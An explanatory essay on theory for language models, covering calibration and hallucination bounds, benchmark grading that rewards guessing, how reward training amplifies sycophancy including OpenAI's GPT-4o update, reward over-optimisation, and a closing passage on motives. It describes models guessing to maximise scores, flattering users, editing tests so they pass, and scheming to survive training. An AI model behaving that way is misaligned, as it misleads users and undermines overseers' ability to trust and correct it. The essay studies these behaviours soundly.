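Theory can give a minimum rate of false statements, but only for some kinds of fact and only for a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies. The previous section's argument gave no such figure for the effect of rare answers. The derivation goes from the cross-entropy loss to calibration, then from calibration to false statements.

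### Why cross-entropy favours calibration

Suppose a model has to judge statements of which 70 per cent are true, and has no way to tell the true ones from the rest. If it gives each statement a probability $q$ of being true, its average loss is

$$L(q)=-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q).$$

| Probability given to each statement | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
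| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest at 0.70. For any true frequency $v$, the slope of the loss is $(q-v)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative when $q$ is below $v$ and positive when it is above, so the minimum is always at $q=v$.

Some other scoring rules would favour overconfidence. Suppose 70% of the statements are true and the model gives each one a probability $q$ of being true. If it earned $q$ points for each true statement and $1-q$ for each false one, its average score would be $0.3+0.4q$, which is highest when $q=1$. Statisticians call a loss *proper* if its average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper.

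Calibration requires much less than the lowest possible loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when relabelling its outputs could not lower its loss. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to a group of statements of which 70 per cent are true, changing every 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the loss on that group by 0.15 nats, and we can do this without knowing anything more about the statements. A perfectly calibrated predictor can still be nearly useless, like a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

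A network can't easily compute relabellings that change abruptly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version that allows only gradual ones. For squared error, a measure they call the smooth calibration error is at most the square root of the reduction in loss that gradual relabelling could achieve. If that reduction is at most 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. They prove a similar result for cross-entropy.

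Whether a large network meets this condition is less certain. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a few extra layers could do the relabelling, so a well-trained network should already have made any such gain. Simpler models may be unable to do the relabelling. The paper's counterexample uses logistic regression on two classes of points, one spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly calibrated.

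The condition must also hold on new data. Older image networks fitted small training sets so closely that their loss on new images was far from its minimum, and they were poorly calibrated. Many language models see each piece of text only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) builds on the same approach to bound the calibration error when training also penalises large parameters.

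### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Calibration can require a model that generates text to produce plausible false statements, usually called *hallucinations*. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for *arbitrary* facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as those in a post about who ate what for lunch, where and when.

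In this setting, each training document states at most one such fact, every stated fact is true, and the documents are independent draws from a fixed source. The *missing mass* is the chance that the next document states a fact absent from the training data. We can estimate it by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of documents. This works because, if we remove one document, the fact it states is absent from the rest exactly when that fact appeared only once. The share of documents whose fact appears only once therefore approximates the chance that a further document will state a new one.

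Suppose this share is 20 per cent. Facts in the training data then make up only 80 per cent of new documents, so a calibrated model must give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods. About a fifth of the statements the model generates are therefore false.

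With a probability of at least 99 per cent, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

$$\text{rate of falsehoods}\;\ge\; M-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $M$ is the share of facts that appear once and $n$ is the number of documents. The third term allows for unseen statements that happen to be true, and the last for error in estimating the missing mass. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

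For example, take a million posts about lunches, half of which state a fact that appears nowhere else. If there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact and the miscalibration is 0.05, the bound is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 44 per cent.

At this level of confidence, the same formula gives no useful bound for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is negative unless nearly every birthday appears only once.

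### From generating statements to classifying them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that does apply to birthdays and also allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know". The paper compares generating valid statements with recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. We can use any language model to take this test by counting an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The theorem relates the share of items misclassified, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), to the rate at which the model generates errors:

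$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total true probability of those statements.

The proof looks at misclassified items on each side of the threshold:

- **Errors above the threshold.** Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, and the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is over twice as much.
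- **Valid statements below the threshold.** Suppose these make up a share $m$ of real text, and so $m/2$ of the test. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold a total probability of about $m$, give or take $\delta$. The valid statements there can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.

In both cases, the model generates errors at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies items.

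We can expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. Suppose we multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a number $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The slope of the cross-entropy loss at $s=1$ is exactly $\delta$, up to its sign, so if $\delta$ were not zero, a slight change in $s$ would lower the loss. This is the relabelling argument applied to a single kind of relabelling.

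The theorem also covers errors caused by a poor model rather than by missing information. A model that predicts each word from the previous two makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two sentences are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

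For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the *singleton rate* $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples whose question receives an answer only once in the data. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 per cent and a $\delta$ of 0.02, the bound depends heavily on $N$:

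| Training examples | Allowance for chance, $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 5.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 16.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least 20 per cent of all birthday facts. This bound applies in the limit of a huge dataset and perfect calibration, and the 20 per cent is a made-up figure for illustration.

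### Four models with the same training data

A small example shows what the bound fixes. Suppose people ask for birthdays, and the training data contain the answer to 80 per cent of the questions. For the other 20 per cent, all 365 dates are equally likely. Four models could behave as follows:

| Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | $\delta$ | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | Every date equally likely | 0 | 19.9% |
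| Right date | Always 1 January | 0.2 | 19.9% |
| Right date | Always "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0% |
| Every date and "I don't know" equally likely | The same | 0 | 99.5% |

Cross-entropy strongly favours the first model. On an unfamiliar question, that model gives the true date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9 nats. The third model gives the true date a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, assuming the training text states the date. Pretraining therefore penalises the only model here that makes no false statements.

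The fourth model is also calibrated, but it is nearly always wrong. The bound gives only a minimum error rate, and a calibrated model's error rate can be far above it. A low loss on familiar questions rules this model out, but it wouldn't rule out one that had forgotten a tenth of the familiar dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the minimum can't be much higher.

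The bound also doesn't determine which false dates a model will give. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The theory explains why a pretrained model would give some wrong date, and some dates might be likelier than others because they are common answers.

How well the conclusion applies to a real model depends mostly on $\delta$, and a low average loss does not guarantee that $\delta$ is small for a particular kind of fact. Suppose a model answers unfamiliar birthday questions with "I don't know" 99 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the dates. Its loss on those questions is 4.6 nats higher than the first model's. If such questions account for one token in ten million, this adds less than a millionth of a nat to the average. So by the loss-budget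 argument, a model could have a very low average loss and still almost never invent a birthday. The case for calibration depends instead on training having found every simple change that lowers the loss, even slightly. That is plausible for a change that affects all kinds of fact at once, but less so for one that affects only birthdays.

### Objections to the assumptions

One objection is that few facts appear only once in a corpus that covers much of the web. Kalai and Vempala reply that developers remove duplicates, and that obscure documents such as public meeting notes contain many details that are not repeated elsewhere. They add that, under the power laws common in language, a constant share of items may appear only once however large the dataset becomes. These arguments make a substantial singleton rate credible for some kinds of fact, but finding the actual rate would require a count.

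Real training data contain errors and repeated text, and the world they describe changes. Kalai and Vempala deliberately assumed ideal conditions, because if a model makes false statements even with perfect data, bad data can't be their only cause. They expect worse data to produce more errors. This seems right for false sentences in the corpus, but repeated text makes the singleton rate harder to interpret. If ten websites copy one obituary, its facts no longer count as singletons, although the copies add no information about other people's birthdays.

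The facts may also be less arbitrary than the theory assumes. Kalai and Vempala concede that if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and make fewer false statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise limits the result to facts that a model must learn by repetition, such as the year a novel came out, and excludes facts that follow from rules.

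Academic references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times and the theory gives little reason to expect invented ones. Yet invented references became one of the best-known failures of chatbots. This doesn't contradict the theory, which gives only a lower bound on the rate of false statements, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models had too little capacity to store every title. But it means that a high rate of false statements is not in itself evidence for the theory. A better test is to vary the singleton rate and the calibration and see whether the rate of false statements changes as predicted. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) studied this relationship in a controlled setting. The results largely support it, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes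 hallucinations* (2026), a later version of their work published in *Nature*.

The minimum rate of false statements that theory implies can differ widely with the formal setting and its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must make some false statements from the claim that it makes them at about the rate of the missing mass. It also notes that in one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound, which assumes less about the probabilities of unseen facts, the error term grows with the corpus until the bound no longer constrains the rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) uses a different formal model, in which an adversary chooses the examples and the algorithm must generate new valid strings. For some collections of languages, the adversary can prevent the algorithm from ever generating a valid string.

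Kalai and colleagues argue that these theorems don't make false statements inevitable, and they describe a system that never makes one. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem doesn't apply to this system because it isn't a calibrated model of text, but it answers very few questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies the trade-off between avoiding errors and answering many questions, and notes that a system can trivially avoid all errors by never answering.

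### How grading affects guessing

After pretraining, developers can train a model to abstain when it is unsure, but many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. If asked for 365 birthdays it doesn't know, a model that guesses every time would on average gain one point and make 364 false statements.

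A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A model that wants the highest score should answer when its chance of being right is above $t$ and otherwise abstain:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure | Average score if 95% sure |
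|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as the 2026 version has it.)

Here the reward determines an exact cut-off for answering, but only for a model that can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time when its estimate is 80 per cent will answer when the threshold is 75 per cent and lose points.

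If developers train a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, the first scoring rule is the training objective. Public benchmarks have a less direct effect, because developers use them to choose between models and methods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might score "I don't know" lower than a response with factual errors. These findings show that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from it. Developers can also reward abstention directly. *I-CALM* (2026) reviews methods that do this during training, and methods that leave the model unchanged but add a procedure for withholding doubtful answers.

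### Measured calibration and false-statement rates

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is OpenAI's 2023 test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. Kalai and Vempala interpreted this as the trade-off their theory suggests, in which post-training reduces false statements but worsens calibration. In a later talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala blamed post-training that scores "I don't know" the same as an error, which he said destroys calibration and encourages confident guessing.

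The charts are consistent with both accounts. In the four-model example, the model that always answers "1 January" and the model that abstains are equally badly calibrated, but only the first makes false statements. A loss of calibration therefore doesn't show whether false statements have become more or less common.

Confidence that a model states in words is a separate matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, all reported accuracy scores were still below 30 per cent in mid-2025, and most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a rate of false statements, because a model that always reports zero confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100 per cent if they are all correct.

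In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They reported each model's score with no penalty for errors and with a penalty of one point. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
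| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The published scores are rounded, so these figures could be off by about a point, or by a few points in the last column. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison between models.

The two ways of counting wrong answers rank the models differently. Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers overall, but when it didn't get a question right, it almost never abstained. Readers of other reports therefore need to know which count was used. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored a record 57 per cent on another knowledge test with a hallucination rate of nearly 90 per cent. Both figures can be right only if the hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly.

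An answer marked wrong on such a test is also not always made up. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model may be repeating a common misconception, and that a test that requires an exact match can reject a valid answer missing from its list of accepted answers.

These figures do not test the lower bound. The bound applies to a calibrated model answering questions like those in its training data, but these models had been post-trained and the test has its own selection of questions. The results also do not include the singleton rate for the facts in SimpleQA.

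The experiment does test the effect of grading. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method for reducing false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Grok 4, this cut wrong answers from 47 to 15 per cent, but also cut right answers from 49 to 36 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

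Stating the rule also exposed misplaced confidence. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero when an error lost them 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers given were right, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence.

A trained model's rate of false statements can change with the prompt, and the clearest evidence comes from GPT-5-mini. On the ordinary SimpleQA questions, it was wrong on 20.8 per cent and abstained on 63.2 per cent. When told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty and that it should always make its best guess, it was wrong on 76.7 per cent and abstained on 1.5 per cent. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent. The training objective and parameters were the same in both cases, so this model's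 rate of false statements can't be derived without taking the prompt into account.

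## What does a reward predict about a model's traits and motives?

A reward predicts which answers will become more common during training. To predict how common they will become, we also need to know how common they were at the start and how strongly training favours the reward. Motives are harder to predict, because several motives can produce the same rewarded answers.

A perfect next-token predictor reproduces the frequencies in its pretraining data, whereas a model that only maximises reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was in that data. Developers seldom want such an extreme change, because the reward is only a rough measure of what they care about. So they often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

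### The optimum with a penalty

For a given prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. We can rewrite this expression as

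$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. The first term is the same whatever $\pi$ is, and the second is at its best when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So at the optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

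Suppose there are two possible answers, one flattering and one frank, and the flattering one receives 0.5 more reward. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$. If flattery starts at 20 per cent, its odds are 1 to 4. With $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is about 2.7, and flattery rises to about 40 per cent. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 148, and flattery rises to 97 per cent.

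| Flattery at the start | After training with β = 1 | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 99% |

Flattery becomes more common in every case, so here the reward gap determines the direction of the change. But the same gap can lead to a final rate anywhere from 0.2 to 99 per cent. An answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero, no matter how much reward it would receive.

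Developers usually fit the reward to comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two answers. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. A reward gap of 0.5 therefore means that raters pick the flattering answer 62 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, this mild preference is enough to produce a model that flatters in 97 per cent of its answers.

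These figures assume that training reaches the optimum. If it stops early, the change is usually smaller. With no penalty, the optimum is always the highest-scoring answer, and how close the model gets depends on when training stops.

### How the direction can change

In practice, flattering answers don't all earn the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's answers when a user states a false belief and the model can agree or correct the user in many different ways. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over agreeing answers to the same average over correcting ones.

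When the penalty is strong, only the average rewards matter. If $p$ is the starting rate of agreement and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two average rewards, agreement changes by about $p(1-p)\Delta/\beta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. A model that is already confident of the facts should therefore change little under a strong penalty.

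When the penalty is weak, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.5. Among agreeing answers, 95 per cent get 0 and the other 5 per cent, perhaps the most charming ones, get 3, for an average of 0.15. If 20 per cent of answers agree at the start, that share falls to about 19 per cent with $\beta=2$ but rises to 66 per cent with $\beta=0.5$. So when there are many possible answers, the average reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls only if the penalty is strong.

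Raters' choices also need careful interpretation, because the kind of answer they choose more often can have a lower average reward. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs of answers, each with one agreeing answer and one correction. Raters pick the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine of the pairs, but the correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins most of the comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so the one strong preference for correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign of the average log-odds determines the sign of the average reward gap, as long as the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly.

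One study tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, it sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, so reward training should make the model less sycophantic on most prompts.

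They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where they had measured a gap in favour of agreement, and rarer on the others. We would expect this, since a scorer that favours agreement will tend to select it. But they had measured the gap on a different model's answers, so the result shows that the gap carries over to some extent. They tested only the direction of the change, not whether its size matched the formula.

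### Sycophancy and human preferences

The best-known early evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though raters also tended to favour truthful answers.

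No single feature changed the probability of winning a comparison by more than about 6 percentage points, but even an effect that small can change a model's behaviour substantially. If two answers differ only in one such feature and raters pick one of them 56 per cent of the time, the reward gap is about 0.24. With $\beta=0.1$, the model's probability of giving the preferred answer would rise from 20 per cent to about 74 per cent.

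How often a reward model scores agreement higher also depends on the answer it is compared with. For 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against corrections with and without an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher almost half the time. Human raters also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they can't have chosen the agreeing answers because those answers were polite to them.

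Sharma and colleagues optimised against this reward model in two ways. With best-of-N sampling, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, it became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor feedback to what the user liked. The same trait therefore changed in opposite directions under the same reward model. The two tests started from different models, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts. Either difference could change the balance of rewards between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them.

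Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and took this as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contribute to it. They add that training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but this did not happen.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

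OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the several already used in reinforcement learning. User feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

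Invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose the main signal gives flattery 0.5 less reward than frankness, and user feedback gives it 0.8 more. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the combined gap is −0.24, and with $\beta=0.1$ flattery falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If we change only the weights, making them equal, the gap is +0.15 and flattery rises from 20 per cent to 53 per cent.

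OpenAI's account fits this arithmetic, but the company gave it after the event and called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no test that removed only the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data.

The tests OpenAI used to decide on a release did not include a specific one for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, a trial that measures their approval can easily miss sycophancy caused by training on that approval.

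### Sycophancy before preference training

Reward training can only change a model's existing rate of sycophancy, so we also need to know how sycophantic the model is beforehand. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, from pretrained models to released assistants. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

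They measured the model's *lead*, the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the one a user suggests. They then added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" to the prompt and measured the *push*, the amount by which the suggestion reduced that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a pretrained model with a lead of 1 would switch after a push of 1.5, but a later version with a lead of 5 would not switch after a push of 3, even though the suggestion had twice the influence.

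This is roughly what happened in several model families. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. The released models therefore switched answers less often than their pretrained versions because their leads were larger, not because suggestions had less influence on them. A drop in agreement can thus look like a drop in sycophancy when the model has only become firmer about all its answers, including the wrong ones.

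The pretrained models also already gave more weight to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons across models and datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same source had more influence before and after post-training. This makes sense for models that predict human text, where an expert's statement is often a good clue to what comes next.

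The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or an alternative. Pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave them up more often than its pretrained version did at the same level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least certain, and between 6 and 52 per cent, depending on the model, where they were most certain.

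When the user's objection named an alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got right. The same sentence changed only 12 to 52 per cent of answers when it came before the question. Most of these models switched almost as often when they were more certain, but Qwen2.5's released version switched much less often as its certainty grew.

Models already gave way after supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so preference training alone does not explain this. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned model gave way most, and preference training then reduced the rate. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage. Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of each training recipe caused the difference. They also tested only two-turn conversations and read the model's answer from a single token, so the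 rates may not hold for longer exchanges or for models that reason before answering.

Sycophancy may divide further into distinct kinds. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three hypothesised kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text told them apart with 57.8 per cent accuracy, but the model's internal states separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and notes that current research doesn't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Anyone who predicts "more sycophancy" from a reward therefore needs to specify the behaviour and how they would measure it.

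### Optimising an imperfect reward too far

A learned reward is only an estimate of what people want. Training a model to score higher on it usually improves the model's answers at first, but eventually the model produces answers that score well because of errors in the estimate, a problem called *over-optimisation*.

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised language models against the smaller reward models. This let them track how the gold score changed during optimisation.

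Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model. The gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a'-b'\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, for example, the peak is at $d=2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

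Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then extended the test to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, and the curve still held. It correctly predicted the size of an effect, but they had found its form by experiment rather than deriving it from the objective, and anyone who wants to use it must first measure its constants. These constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so measurements on small reward models can help predict results for larger ones.

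In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, and acted much like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the original model than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so distances are not directly comparable between the two methods.

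Over-optimisation can also occur in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than those in the dataset.

A more recent result derives a limit on the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, imagine that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A model starts with no information about these rewards and learns from $M$ comparisons, each between two answers. If its divergence from the starting model is at most $K$, its average gain in true reward is at most

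$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is suitable for a given prompt.

Two things limit how well the model can do on average. The first is how far it may move, since a small divergence doesn't let it concentrate on the very best answers. The second is the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and the model's average can't exceed the best suitable answer among them. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly with more draws. If $p=1$ and $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations, an increase of only 38 per cent.

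Aouad and colleagues also prove that some sets of comparisons allow gains of the same order as this limit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on the theory explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The theory comes closer than most results in this area to deriving the size of an effect, though researchers still have to measure the spread of the rewards. It applies to the overall reward, and a model could gain the same amount by becoming more accurate, more polite or more flattering, depending on what the raters liked.

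### Different motives, same reward

People often ask why a model gives its rewarded answers because they want to predict what it will do in situations that training didn't cover. A motive here is a hidden factor that helps explain and predict behaviour, and it need not involve feelings or an inner life. For example, a model that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests might behave as if it aims to write good code, or as if it aims to pass the tests. While the tests are reliable, both aims lead to the same programs and the same reward. When the model can edit the tests, the aims lead to different behaviour, because editing the tests can make them pass without improving the code.

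Mallen and Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the *behavioral selection model* in 2025 to reason about such cases. They think of a trained model as containing many patterns of computation that influence its actions. When training reinforces an action, the patterns that led to it gain influence. Very different patterns can gain influence this way. One might aim at reward itself. Another might aim at something that matters only after training and pursue reward to survive until then, which is known as *scheming*. A third might be a patchwork of narrower drives that happen to earn high reward together. Since these can all do equally well in training, the outcome also depends on which patterns were likely before the reward was applied.

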